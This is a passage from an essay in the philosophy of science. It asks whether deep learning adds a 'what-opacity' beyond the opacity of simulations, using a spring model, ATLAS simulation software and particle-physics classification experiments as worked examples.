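# Whether deep learning creates a new kind of opacity beyond simulation

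## What do simulations and trained networks each hide from their users?

A computer simulation calculates how a system behaves from equations or rules that its makers wrote down. Scientists use simulations to forecast the weather, follow the formation of galaxies and work out what a particle detector ought to record. The makers of a neural network instead write down a very flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers by comparing the formula's output with data. In some sciences, including particle physics, researchers now use both simulations and neural networks, sometimes for the same job.

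Neither a simulation nor a trained network lets its users follow, step by step, how it reached a result. Philosophers of science call this opacity, and for about two decades they have argued over how much it matters for simulations. Deep learning, the training of networks with several internal layers, has reopened the argument. Some philosophers hold that users of a trained network, unlike users of a simulation, don't know what model of the data the program contains. Others reply that this is more of the same opacity, or that scientists lived with it long before computers. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what goes into each kind of program.

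### From equations to a run

In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the term, a simulation uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Work on one starts with a conceptual model of the target, the part of the world that the scientists want to learn about: they decide which things in it matter and which to leave out. They put that model into equations. The equations usually describe continuous change, while a computer can carry out only finitely many operations, so the scientists then discretise, which means that they replace the smooth flow of time with small steps and, where needed, continuous space with a grid. A programmer writes the resulting recipe as code. Finally somebody runs the code on a particular machine with particular starting values, and numbers come out. (In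 the social sciences there may be no equations for the whole system, only rules for individuals, but the makers still write the rules.)

A weight bouncing on a spring is a simple enough example to work through by hand. Without friction, and in units where the angular frequency is 1, its position $x$ and velocity $v$ obey $x' = v$ and $v' = -x$. If the weight is released from rest at $x = 1$, its position follows a cosine forever, and its amplitude, $\sqrt{x^2+v^2}$, stays at exactly 1.

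The simplest way to discretise these equations is the explicit Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step of length $h$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,x_n.$$

With $h = 0.1$, the first three steps put the weight at 1, 0.99 and 0.97, with velocities of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.299. Nothing looks wrong so far. But square both equations and add them, and the cross terms cancel:

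$$x_{n+1}^2 + v_{n+1}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(x_n^2 + v_n^2).$$

So the amplitude grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, about half a per cent, at every step. After 1,000 steps, or just under sixteen swings, the simulated weight is swinging $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as far as it did at the start, even though the equations contain no source of energy.

The user of this simulation can still hunt the error down, because she knows the equations and knows that they conserve energy. Practitioners call this part of the work verification. They check whether the code carries out the intended recipe and whether the recipe comes close to the true solution of the equations. Often no true solution is available for comparison, and then the most important check, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to refine the steps and see whether the output settles down. Here it does. Over the same stretch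 of time, the amplitude grows 1.65-fold with steps of 0.01 but by only 5 per cent with steps of 0.001, so the growth comes from the discretisation, not from the spring. The programmer can easily fix this by updating the velocity first and using the *new* velocity to update the position. The amplitude then stays within 3 per cent of its starting value, even with the coarse step of 0.1.

None of this addresses validation, the question of whether the equations represent the target well enough for the intended purpose. A real spring loses energy to friction, and if the equations leave friction out, refining the steps will not correct the omission.

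### From data to fixed parameters

A network consists of nodes in layers, and each layer passes numbers on to the next. The layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, explain the idea with a tiny network for the "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two input nodes, one hidden layer of two nodes, and one output node. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. The output node weights and adds once more. In one line,

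$$y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\max(0,\; W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}) + b,$$

where $W$ holds four weights, $\mathbf{c}$ two biases and $\mathbf{w}$ two more weights, and $b$ is a last bias. That makes nine parameters, a parameter being any number in a model that one can adjust.

A person can find suitable values with pencil and paper. In one solution, the first hidden node adds the two inputs, the second does the same and subtracts 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For the inputs (1, 1), the hidden nodes give 2 and 1, so the output is 0. For (1, 0), they give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. In another solution that works equally well, one hidden node computes $x_1 - x_2$, the other computes $x_2 - x_1$, and the output node adds whatever is positive. The two networks give the same output for all four possible inputs but compute different intermediate quantities.

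In training, nobody picks the values. The programmers choose a loss function, which measures how far the output $y$ lies from the desired output $t$, for instance $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. They start the parameters off somewhere, typically at small random values, and show the network an example. Say that the inputs are (1, 1), so that the target output is 0, and that the untrained network gives 0.6. The loss changes with the output at the rate $y - t = 0.6$, and the output changes one for one with the final bias $b$, so the loss changes with $b$ at the rate 0.6 as well. The training program therefore lowers $b$ a little. With a learning rate of 0.1, it subtracts 0.06. It does the same for the eight other parameters, using the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output through the layers (this is backpropagation). The whole update is

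$$\theta' = \theta - \varepsilon\,\nabla L,$$

with $\theta$ for all the parameters together, $\varepsilon$ for the learning rate and $\nabla L$ for the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Hence the name, gradient descent.

In practice the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples and goes through the data many times. Boge and Grünke mention that tens of thousands of passes may be necessary. The programmers also test the network on examples it was not trained on, because a network can fit its training data very closely and still do badly on new data. Once they are satisfied, they stop training and the parameters no longer change. The trained network is then an ordinary function, as fixed as the rule for the spring.

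The makers of a network choose the number of layers and nodes, the function that each node computes, the loss, the learning rate and the data, but they do not choose the values of the weights, and could not do so for networks of a useful size. Boge and Grünke discuss a network that physicists trained to distinguish collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from collisions that leave the same debris without one. It had five hidden layers of 300 nodes each and was trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions. There are 360,000 weights between the hidden layers alone, and about $10^{12}$ routes by which a number in the first hidden layer can affect one in the last.

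### Which elements does a user need to know?

The definition of opacity that most of the literature starts from is the one in Humphreys (2009). In plain words, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if she could not come to know them all, given the kind of creature she is. Boge and Grünke put the basic notion into symbols. Leaving out a clause about the agent's nature that does no work at this stage, a process $p$ is opaque to agent $X$ at time $t$ when

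$$\exists i_p\,\big(R(i_p, X, t) \wedge \neg K(X, i_p, t)\big),$$

that is, when some piece of information about the process is relevant to the agent and the agent does not know it. For essential opacity they add that this is so at every time.

On this reading, the step a user is missing can differ from case to case. Anyone with access to the code can look up any particular step of a simulation or a training run, because the rules for getting from one step to the next are written down. But no human can take in every step. Boge and Grünke illustrate this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence with unlimited powers of calculation, which could work through both a large simulation and the training of a network. This kind of opacity depends on human limits, and it can be total for one person and slight for a team with good tools.

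The definition depends almost entirely on the phrase "epistemically relevant", and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the phrase is unclear, because one can divide a computation into elements in many ways. If we divide the spring simulation coarsely, it has one element, the approximate solution of two equations. The user knows that element, so the simulation is not opaque to her. If we divide it finely, it has 4,000 elements, since each of the 1,000 steps takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. She has not looked at most of these, but it is hard to see why she should, and if they are irrelevant, the simulation is again not opaque. Either way, the definition does not give the result Humphreys wanted, that large simulations are opaque.

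Boge and Grünke define relevance by the user's aims. They count a piece of information about a process as epistemically relevant if it helps to justify accepting the output for its purpose, or if it gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. The growth factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ meets both conditions, because it shows that the output should be rejected and why. The 617th subtraction meets neither, unless the processor got it wrong. Relevance in this sense depends on circumstances, which makes it hard to list the relevant elements in advance, but the definition seems to fit how people debug programs.

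A user can also have justification for accepting or rejecting a result without insight into what produced it. Someone who compares the simulated spring with a table of cosines learns that she must throw the result away, but not why it is wrong. Two lines of algebra show her the cause without her going through any of the thousand steps. Boge and Grünke draw on Richard Feynman's remark that understanding an equation means being able to say what its solutions are like without solving it.

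Beisbart prefers to start again from the ordinary meaning of "opaque". He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is useful for comparing how opaque different methods are. It also includes understanding, whereas an earlier attempt to sharpen Humphreys's definition covered only whether a person could check all the steps of a justification by hand.

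The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how programmers implemented that algorithm in code. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the machine and the input data. In the spring example, a user with functional transparency knows the Euler rule. A user with structural transparency knows which lines of the program apply that rule, and whether one of them has a plus sign in place of a minus. A user with run transparency knows the step length and starting values entered for a particular run, and how that computer rounded its numbers. A person can have any of these kinds of knowledge and lack the others. The user who found the growth factor had functional transparency, which would not have protected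 her from the misplaced sign.

### ATLAS, or the same thing with two million lines

The standard example of opacity in a full-scale simulation in this debate is the simulation software of ATLAS, one of the large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Physicists there simulate collisions to learn what the detector would record if a given theory were true. They generally simulate two to three times as many collisions as they record, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment at the LHC* (2024).

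*The ATLAS Simulation Infrastructure* (Aad, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) describes the three main steps of the simulation chain in detail. First, an event generator simulates the particles from a collision between protons. A second program, built on the toolkit GEANT4, tracks each long-lived particle through a model of the detector and records where it deposits energy. The third step, digitisation, converts those deposits into the voltages and currents that the detector's electronics would have produced, with noise added. Simulated and real data then go through the same analysis software.

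Each step contains many partial models. In the event generator alone, Boge and Grünke list separate models for the hardest scattering between constituents of the protons, the shower of further particles it sets off, the clumping of these into composite particles, and the decay of the unstable ones. The structure of the hardest scattering follows from the theory of the strong force. At the low energies where composite particles form, the usual approximation to that theory breaks down, and physicists must choose among several models based on observed regularities. The two standard general-purpose generators have traditionally even used different variables to track the progress of a shower. The detector model draws on atomic, nuclear, solid-state and particle physics. Boge and Grünke ask "who can really tell" what a given combination of these choices will do.

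The amount of code also makes the simulation opaque. Boge and Grünke put the figure on the order of a million lines. Aad and colleagues count more, with about 250,000 lines in the simulation project and another 2 million in the ATLAS projects it depends on, excluding external packages. The collaboration's software has grown since. *Software and computing for Run 3* gives almost 5.2 million lines for the whole repository, which also covers the reconstruction of real data and much else. About 450 people share the central work on software and computing support. So no physicist has read all the code, and the compiled machine instructions may run to a hundred times as many lines.

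By Humphreys's definition, this looks like a clear case of essential opacity. Boge and Grünke think that verdict is too quick, because physicists have several ways to recover the relevant elements. The 250,000 lines of simulation code come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, along with manuals and wikis, though Boge and Grünke admit that documentation is often sloppy. More importantly, physicists wrote each part on purpose and know which piece of physics it represents, so they can work out how the parts interact before anyone runs them. For example, the same set of outgoing particles can come from the hard scattering calculation or from the shower program, so naively combining the two would count it twice. Physicists foresaw this double counting from the structure of the models and built in a procedure that rejects events in the overlap, so that each configuration counts once.

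The program also keeps a record, which physicists call "truth", of which particles the generator produced, where a photon turned into an electron and a positron, and which particle left which deposit. Real collisions have no such record. For a simulated event, an analyst can compare the record with what the analysis software reconstructed.

Aad and colleagues also describe how the software is tested. A fresh build appears every night and goes through basic checks of its functions, and a subset of builds undergoes 50 further simulation tests. On a few builds, testers run the entire chain over several days, using events generated on Monday for detector simulation on Tuesday and digitisation on Wednesday. If any of these full-chain tests fails, the release goes back for repair. A release that passes must then produce a validation sample of about 360,000 events. Experts from the detector and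 physics groups run real analyses on this sample, such as reconstructing the mass of the Z boson from the two muons it decays into. These analyses can reveal a shift of a few per cent in reconstructed energy that smaller samples would miss.

Most of this checking compares a new release with an old one, which catches changes but misses any error present in both. The physicists also have outside evidence. They compared the simulation with measurements in test beams and with cosmic rays, compared its results for one part of the detector with those of a rival program, FLUKA, and "weighed" parts of the simulated detector to check whether the amount of material was within a few per cent of that in the real detector.

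Creel's distinctions are useful here because some surprises at ATLAS do not come from the physics. The programmers found that adding many small energy deposits in single-precision numbers, which keep about seven digits, altered the total through truncation. The fault was in how the code stored numbers, not in the algorithm or the model of the detector, and the remedy was to add in double precision and shorten only the final sum. Memory use also rose during long jobs in sporadic jumps of about ten megabytes, and Aad and colleagues report that nobody fully understood the source. They also concede that their automatic tests are unlikely to catch a bug that shows up in far fewer than one event in a thousand.

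Boge and Grünke conclude that physicists at ATLAS have a fair amount of transparency, and that these simulations are highly opaque only if one counts details of the code that matter for neither justification nor insight. That may be slightly generous, because the tests mainly supply justification, while the modular design and the truth record supply insight only to people who know the relevant module. Still, anyone can find out what a part of the program is meant to represent, because somebody wrote it to represent something. The case for a new kind of opacity in deep learning depends on the contrast with trained networks, whose weights nobody set by hand and whose users may not know which features of the data the network relies on (what-opacity). The contrast holds only if a simulation, even one in which physicists had to fit some of the numbers to measurements, is opaque only in how the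 computer works through equations that its makers already know.

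## Why would training add a second kind of opacity?

Florian Boge, one of the two philosophers who found the ATLAS simulations fairly transparent, argued in 2022 that trained networks are opaque to their users in a way that no simulation is. Three years earlier, he and Grünke had denied that networks bring any new kind of opacity to science. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge restates the idea using AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Experimenters have determined roughly 300,000 protein structures, while AI has added predictions for more than 200 million. Biologists can use these predictions without knowing why a protein folds as it does, perhaps partly because they don't know what information the network extracts from the chains.

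### From how-opacity to what-opacity

Nobody can follow in detail how gradient descent moves millions of weights to their final values. Boge calls this "h-opacity", short for how-opacity, and attributes it to complexity. He concedes at the outset that it is continuous with the opacity of simulations, because the problem is the same but with more steps to follow.

He also doubts that how-opacity does much harm to scientific understanding, and he supports this with an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which two groups of residents live on a grid like a chessboard and move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Even mild preferences produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Someone can learn from this model without knowing which programming language a later researcher used for it, or whether a computer was used at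 all. If not knowing how the computation is carried out does so little harm, and people who use networks still struggle to understand what the networks predict, then they must be missing something else.

For Boge, the missing piece is what training picked out of the data. He doesn't number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. People who build a simulation begin by conceptualising its target. People who build a network begin by conceptualising data, and have to establish any deeper connection with the target afterwards.
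2. The parameters of a trained network are content-free: the network can predict well without anyone assigning them a meaning.
3. When a trained network predicts well, it does so because training picked out complex features of the data that nobody specified.
4. Those features matter to scientists, because they bear on how the data came about, and scientists often don't know what they are.
5. In a simulation, whatever makes the inputs lead to the outputs is in the algorithm, and people wrote the algorithm.
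6. So users of a trained network face an opacity that users of a simulation don't: they do not know what the network has learned.

Boge calls this "w-opacity", for what-opacity. He fits it to Humphreys's definition of opacity, in which an agent does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of a process. The process is the same as in how-opacity, so he speaks of two dimensions of a single opacity. The agent can be almost anyone in science, including computer scientists, and the unknown elements are the features. In benchmark studies with simulated particle collisions, for example, networks relied on the mass of a particle that had decayed before any detector could register it. A physicist learns much more about the collision from that mass than from a list of the tracks, so Boge counts such features as epistemically relevant.

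His notion of what-opacity doesn't cover the mechanism in the world that produced the data. Scientists never know at first what produced a new kind of data, with or without a computer, so this ignorance can't be specific to neural networks.

Boge's own account of particle physics shows that the contrast between conceptualising a target and conceptualising data is less sharp than the argument suggests. A detector at the Large Hadron Collider produces a stream of bytes, which physicists interpret as deposits of energy. They join the deposits into tracks, assign each track a particle type and a momentum, and take missing energy as the sign of a neutrino. Often they train a network only after these steps, on data already shaped by concepts of the target. Labels add more such concepts. A network called SPINN could help astronomers discover four new pulsars only because they already had the concept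 of a pulsar.

Boge grants that in supervised training, where each example comes with a label, the labels come from a conceptualisation of the target. His contrast is sharpest for unsupervised training, where a program groups unlabelled data, and he expects the worst cases of discovery without understanding there. Even in supervised training, a label specifies only what the output is about. SPINN's users knew that a high score meant "probably a pulsar", but that alone didn't tell them which aspects of the signal had produced the score. So the rest of the argument can hold even if the first step is true only to a degree.

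### Isn't the user of a simulation in the same position?

A forecaster may know every equation in a weather model and still not know which of yesterday's measurements is responsible for the storm in tomorrow's forecast. In this case, an unknown feature of the data seems to drive the result, even though the simulation involves no training.

Boge thinks that this objection rests on a confusion. He replies that what makes initial values lead to one output rather than another is contained in the algorithm, not in the data used to start it. He is plainly right about the simulated spring. The user starts it with a position and a velocity, and she can see from the equations that both affect the amplitude, through $\sqrt{x^2+v^2}$.

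As it stands, though, the reply doesn't separate the two cases. A trained network is also a fixed algorithm, and what makes a new input lead to its output is in the weights, not the input. So the location of the information can't matter much. The important difference seems to be that people wrote the weather model's equations and can state what each one is about. When the forecaster doesn't know a result, she still knows what it follows from, though working it out may be hard. The user of a network has the weights but no such statement of what they mean. I'd repair the premise to say that the makers of a simulation know the content from which its results follow.

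Where scientists have fitted some of a simulation's numbers to observations, that premise is open to attack.

Parts of the argument predate Boge. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that the neural networks of the time raised questions familiar from Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to calculate results. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice, so he concluded that an inscrutable network might still be useful. Boge can agree, since his complaint is about understanding.

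Jenna Burrell came closer to what-opacity in 2016. Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, list the three sources of opacity she distinguished: firms and states keep algorithms secret, most people lack the technical training to read them, and the algorithms work at a scale that even trained people can't follow. On scale, she described a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and the ways humans reason and interpret meanings. She also thought people could build a learning algorithm simple enough to understand, but that it probably wouldn't be very useful. Boge cites her for the complexity that he classes as how-opacity, but her remark about meaning already points to a difficulty that counting steps doesn't capture.

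Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject talk of black boxes altogether. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that we know the mechanistic structure of artificial networks because we designed and built them. Boge could accept this for the layers, nodes and arithmetic, since his argument is about the values of the weights, which nobody designed.

### A spring learned from data

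The simulated spring has a trained counterpart that is small enough to work through. Suppose that someone has measured the position of the weight every 0.1 units of time and knows nothing about forces. She guesses that the next position depends on the last two:

$$x_{n+1} = p\,x_n + q\,x_{n-1}.$$

This is about the smallest network there is, with two inputs, one output, two weights and no hidden layer. Trigonometry shows where training has to end up. The frictionless spring follows a cosine, and for any step $h$,

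$$\cos((n+1)h) + \cos((n-1)h) = 2\cos h\,\cos(nh).$$

So with $h = 0.1$ the right values are $p = 2\cos(0.1)$, or about 1.990, and $q = -1$.

Gradient descent reaches the final weights slowly. If both weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the program averages the gradient over many complete swings, then after one update the weights are about 0.50 and 0.49, so the prediction is close to the average of the last two positions. It takes about 3,000 updates to bring both weights within a thousandth of their final values. Nobody needs to follow those updates one by one, because the final weights are easy to interpret. The angular frequency is $\arccos(p/2)/h$, which is 1. The value of $q$ shows whether there is friction. It would lie between −1 and 0 if the swings were dying away, but it is −1, so the swings keep their size.

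Someone who had never seen a simulation's code could even use the same fit to find a mistake in it from the output. The explicit Euler method put the weight at 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.97, counting the starting position. These positions give two equations, $p + q = 0.99$ and $0.99p + q = 0.97$, so $p = 2$ and $q = -1.01$. This value of $q$ means that the amplitude grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at every step, which is the same error found earlier by algebra.

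Training therefore doesn't by itself hide what a model has learned. $p$ and $q$ are content-free in Boge's sense, because a person can use them to predict the spring's behavior without asking what they mean. A parameter can be content-free and still be perfectly readable, because the term describes what prediction requires.

Adding a hidden layer of ten units, of the kind in the "exclusive or" network, between the inputs and the output increases the number of parameters from two to 41. If all ten units differ, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to order them, and every order gives the same output for every input as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged.

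These millions of equivalent networks don't make the learned model hard to find, because reordering the units doesn't change what the network computes. It only means that "the weight into unit 7" has no fixed role, so comparing two trained networks unit by unit may be pointless. A researcher can still find the frequency by feeding the network two successive positions, feeding each prediction back in, and counting the steps in a swing, which will be about 63.

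A more serious loss concerns cases outside the training data. Write $z$ for the correct prediction, $1.990\,x_n - x_{n-1}$. Two hidden units are enough to produce it, since $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$. Two more units can cap it:

$$y = \max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) - \max(0,z-1.2) + \max(0,-z-1.2).$$

This output equals $z$ when $z$ is between −1.2 and 1.2, and stays at the nearer limit beyond that. If all the training data come from swings of amplitude 1, the capped and uncapped networks both predict them correctly, so any measure of error on those data is the same for both. But if we pull the weight out to 2, the capped network predicts a next position of 1.2, when the correct value is about 1.99. This error could not occur in the two-weight model, because its form guarantees that doubling the inputs doubles the prediction.

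With 41 parameters, a patient person could still discover the cap by algebra or by trying a larger swing. Real training would seldom produce such a simple arrangement, and would probably spread the computation over all ten units. Boge observes that even for small networks that people could inspect in principle, it isn't clear at first what the individual units contribute. A network this small has what-opacity only because no one has yet done the work of analyzing it.

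Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe something similar in climate science. Researchers trained a network on the output of a physical model, to replace a computationally demanding part of the calculation. The network was accurate on test data but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, which took temperatures above those in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh attributes this failure to the network's lack of any representation of the physical processes. The spring example suggests a slightly different diagnosis. The two-weight model also has no representation of force or energy, at least none that anyone put there, but it remains accurate for larger swings because its form is restrictive and happens to suit springs. A flexible network has no such restriction, so its users need to find out what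 it has learned before they can know how far to rely on it.

### How empty are the parameters?

Boge supports the premise about content by comparing a network with the equation for a damped oscillator. The variable in that equation may stand for the position of a weight on a spring, the concentration of a chemical or the size of a population. The other symbols change meaning with it, so the damping term represents friction for the spring and something else for the population. The inputs of the small network for "exclusive or" can also stand for different things, such as propositions or diodes in a circuit, and the meaning of its output changes accordingly. But unlike the symbols in the equation, the network's weights have no meaning in either case, so all the interpretation comes from the inputs and outputs.

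He doesn't regard this as new. His category takes in statistical models that researchers fit to data without any background theory, and formulas such as Rydberg's,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2} - \frac{1}{n_2^2}\right),$$

which gives the wavelengths $\lambda$ of spectral lines from pairs of whole numbers and a constant $R$, but offers no reason why the lines occur. (Bohr's model of the atom later supplied one.) Boge does see a difference of degree, because the parameters of a statistical distribution usually have at least a clear meaning for the data, such as the most probable value or the width. Buijsman and Durán draw a firmer line. Other statistical models, they hold, still represent physical quantities, while networks contain no explicit representations of them.

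*Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, a paper on computer models in psychology, suggests why it matters whether a parameter has content. In the older models it discusses, each theoretical entity represents something in particular, and psychologists have evidence about that specific entity. The paper contrasts these models with networks of dozens or hundreds of simple units and up to thousands of connections. The two weights of the fitted spring meet the older models' standard fairly well, because a sceptic can time the swings with a stopwatch and compare the result with $p$, or watch whether the swings die away and compare that with $q$. No comparable measurement exists for a single weight in the ten-unit network, since the frequency depends on many weights together.

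The answer also depends on how scientists use a network. Buijsman and Durán point out that in neuroscience, artificial neurons can be taken to represent real ones, and weights the strength of the connections between them. The likeness is rough, because real neurons are far more complicated and brains probably don't learn by backpropagation. Still, the parameters then represent something, and Facchini and Termine report that researchers on human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than models made of explicit rules. Boge allows for this. His claim is about networks used as mappings from inputs to outputs that capture patterns in data, which is how particle physicists and climate scientists use them.

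Facchini and Termine call the lack of content semantic opacity. It occurs when the format in which a system stores and manipulates information prevents people from giving that information a meaning. They divide it into content opacity, which concerns what the system has stored, and inferential opacity, which concerns the steps by which it manipulates that information. Semantic opacity can arise because no clear interpretation exists, because one exists but is too hard for the people concerned, or because the available interpretation doesn't suit their purposes. Facchini and Termine distinguish it from access opacity, a limited grasp of how the system is built and how it works, and hold that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. Their distinction gives Boge some independent support because it separates the meaning of a learned model from its workings.

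Their reason for placing deep networks in this category is less convincing. They write that the parameters have a "mere instrumental meaning" as the values that minimise the error of prediction. But 1.990 and −1 were also chosen to minimise that error, and they have a clear physical interpretation, so how a number was found doesn't settle whether someone can interpret it. Facchini and Termine are more convincing when they say that networks lack a *standard* interpretation. A general recipe assigns each symbol in a system of explicit rules to the thing it stands for, whereas somebody has to find an interpretation for a network case by case, and may fail.

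Finding one can require knowledge that nobody has yet. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) uses the same term for this narrower difficulty. It arises when researchers need theoretical assumptions about a subject to translate a model's output into scientific concepts, but the model was supposed to give them insight into that subject. The fitted spring has a mild form of this difficulty, because the formula that turns 1.990 into a frequency comes from knowing that springs follow a cosine. Someone without the idea of regular oscillation could predict the weight's position just as well, but would learn nothing about frequency from the number.

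A referee raised a different objection with Boge. Researchers can associate particular nodes in image-recognition networks with edges or hues, and a large technical literature tries to make such associations explicit. The referee's suggestion was that a trained network may therefore have developed an internal model of the data, which could convey understanding quite directly. Boge answers that models are devices conscious agents use to gain knowledge, and he is very doubtful that present networks are such agents. He says the internal model is "literally nowhere" until scientists construct it themselves. He takes talk of such a model as a metaphor for the fact that a good interpretation of the network can lead people to new models. More mildly, Boge and Grünke accept saying that a network represents a function, but warn against reading any intention into the word "represents".

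This answer seems to cause trouble for Boge's own argument, because if there is no model in the network, it is hard to see what its users fail to know. The capped network suggests a reply. It gives wrong predictions for large swings whether or not anyone regards it as a model of a spring, so its users may still not know how its output depends on its input. Not knowing facts of this sort is enough for what-opacity. The premise that parameters are content-free therefore supports the case for what-opacity less than its place in the argument suggests. It helps to explain why users can't just look up what they want to know, and it matters more for Boge's separate claim that a network doesn't explain the phenomena it predicts. Researchers can test whether a network's predictions depend on a particular feature by removing the feature from the data and seeing whether the predictions get worse, without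 assigning a meaning to any weight.

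## Can what a network learned be studied apart from how it learned it?

A test that removes a feature from the data requires no knowledge of how training went. Boge builds on this to argue that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. He first suggests that two features of opacity are independent if people can address them independently, but decides this is too vague to apply. His working criterion is that people must be able to address them with disjoint sets of variables, each referring to different features of the process.

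Boge has two families of variables in mind. Weights, biases and activation functions (the functions that the nodes compute) describe the method ($h$), while the mass of a particle or the sub-structures of a protein describe the task ($w$). He compares total opacity to a function $O(h, w)$. If researchers can investigate each variable while holding the other fixed, then $h$ and $w$ are separate. Boge thinks many studies reduce both kinds of opacity at once, but his argument needs only one pair of studies that each reduce a different kind alone.

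The pair consists of an experiment in particle physics and one in the theory of deep learning. He also uses an older experiment to show that there is something about the data that scientists could be ignorant of.

### Did the deep network need the masses?

Around 2014, particle physicists mostly classified collisions with shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, or with boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules. They also worked out promising quantities by hand and gave them to these programs as inputs. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested whether a deep network needed these quantities.

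Their main task was the heavy Higgs problem mentioned earlier. In the simulated signal events, a heavy Higgs boson decays in stages into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. In the background events, a pair of top quarks leaves the same debris. Each event came with 21 low-level features, such as the momenta and directions of the visible particles and the momentum that had gone missing. From these, the physicists calculated seven high-level features, the invariant masses of particles that might have existed briefly in between. If a particle $A$ decays into $B$ and $C$, then

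$$m_A^2 = (E_B+E_C)^2 - |\mathbf{p}_B+\mathbf{p}_C|^2,$$

so a real intermediate particle produces a peak at its own mass.

Baldi and colleagues tested every classifier on another 500,000 simulated events and scored each by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random signal event gets a higher output than a random background event. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

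| Classifier | 21 low-level features | 7 masses | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallow network did better with seven masses than with the 21 features that determine them, so it had evidently not learned to compute the masses, or anything as useful, from those features. Adding the masses improved the deep network's score by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks automatically discover the insight contained in the high-level features, and Boge treats those features as a clear case of an unknown "what".

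The scores show only that the masses added almost nothing to what the deep network had already extracted, which could be true even if no part of the network calculates a mass. The gap between 0.800 and 0.880 may be more interesting for Boge's purposes. The deep network had found something useful in the low-level features that the seven masses leave out, and nobody had a name for it. With thresholds set to reject 90 per cent of the background, the deep network kept events near the expected masses but also events far from them. The physicists described this as finding ways to "carve into the background-dominated region", which identifies where the extra events lay but not what distinguished them.

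The size of the effect depends on the problem. In a second task, involving hypothetical supersymmetric particles, the shallow network scored 0.867 on low-level features and the deep one 0.872. Escaping particles carried off too much information for anyone to reconstruct the intermediate masses, and the features physicists devised instead added little. This comparison suggests that there was probably little more to find, but it shows almost nothing else about what the deep network learned.

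This experiment is a poor example of studying the data alone, because the conclusion depends on the depth of the network. Adding the masses raised the score by 0.083 with one hidden layer of 300 nodes, and still raised it by 0.051 when that layer had 10,000 nodes. The gain was only 0.014 with three layers and 0.005 with five. Boge is right not to use the experiment as half of his pair.

### Planing away a quantity

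For the data side of the pair he turns to Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, who borrowed a term from woodworking. To "plane" data in some quantity, they weight every event by the inverse of how common its value is within its class, signal or background. For the invariant mass $m$,

$$w_i = \frac{C}{p(m_i)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the mass in that class and $C$ is a constant. Both distributions become flat, so the mass no longer distinguishes signal from background. Then they train a new network on the weighted events and see how far its score falls.

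Their example was a hypothetical heavy boson, the Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. Photons produce the same pairs and served as the background. The inputs were the energy and momentum of each particle, without the mass. One version of the boson interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does, so theory implies that only the mass separates signal from background. The other version interacts only with left-handed particles, and this also affects the directions in which the electron and positron fly off. The deep networks had three hidden layers of 50 nodes and reached these AUC scores:

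| Training data | Symmetric boson | Left-handed boson |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Mass added as an input | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Mass planed away | 0.494 | 0.626 |
| Mass and rapidity difference planed away | not needed | 0.532 |

Planing away the mass reduced the network's performance to chance for the symmetric boson, but not for the left-handed one. Chang and colleagues noticed in the planed distributions that the electron's rapidity was usually larger in absolute value than the positron's. Rapidity, $y = \tfrac12\log\frac{E+p_z}{E-p_z}$, measures how closely a particle follows the beam. When they planed away both the mass and the rapidity difference, the score fell to 0.032 above chance. That remainder is small but about thirteen times the spread between networks trained from different starting weights. They left open whether it came from physics or from the coarse histograms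 they used to compute the planing weights.

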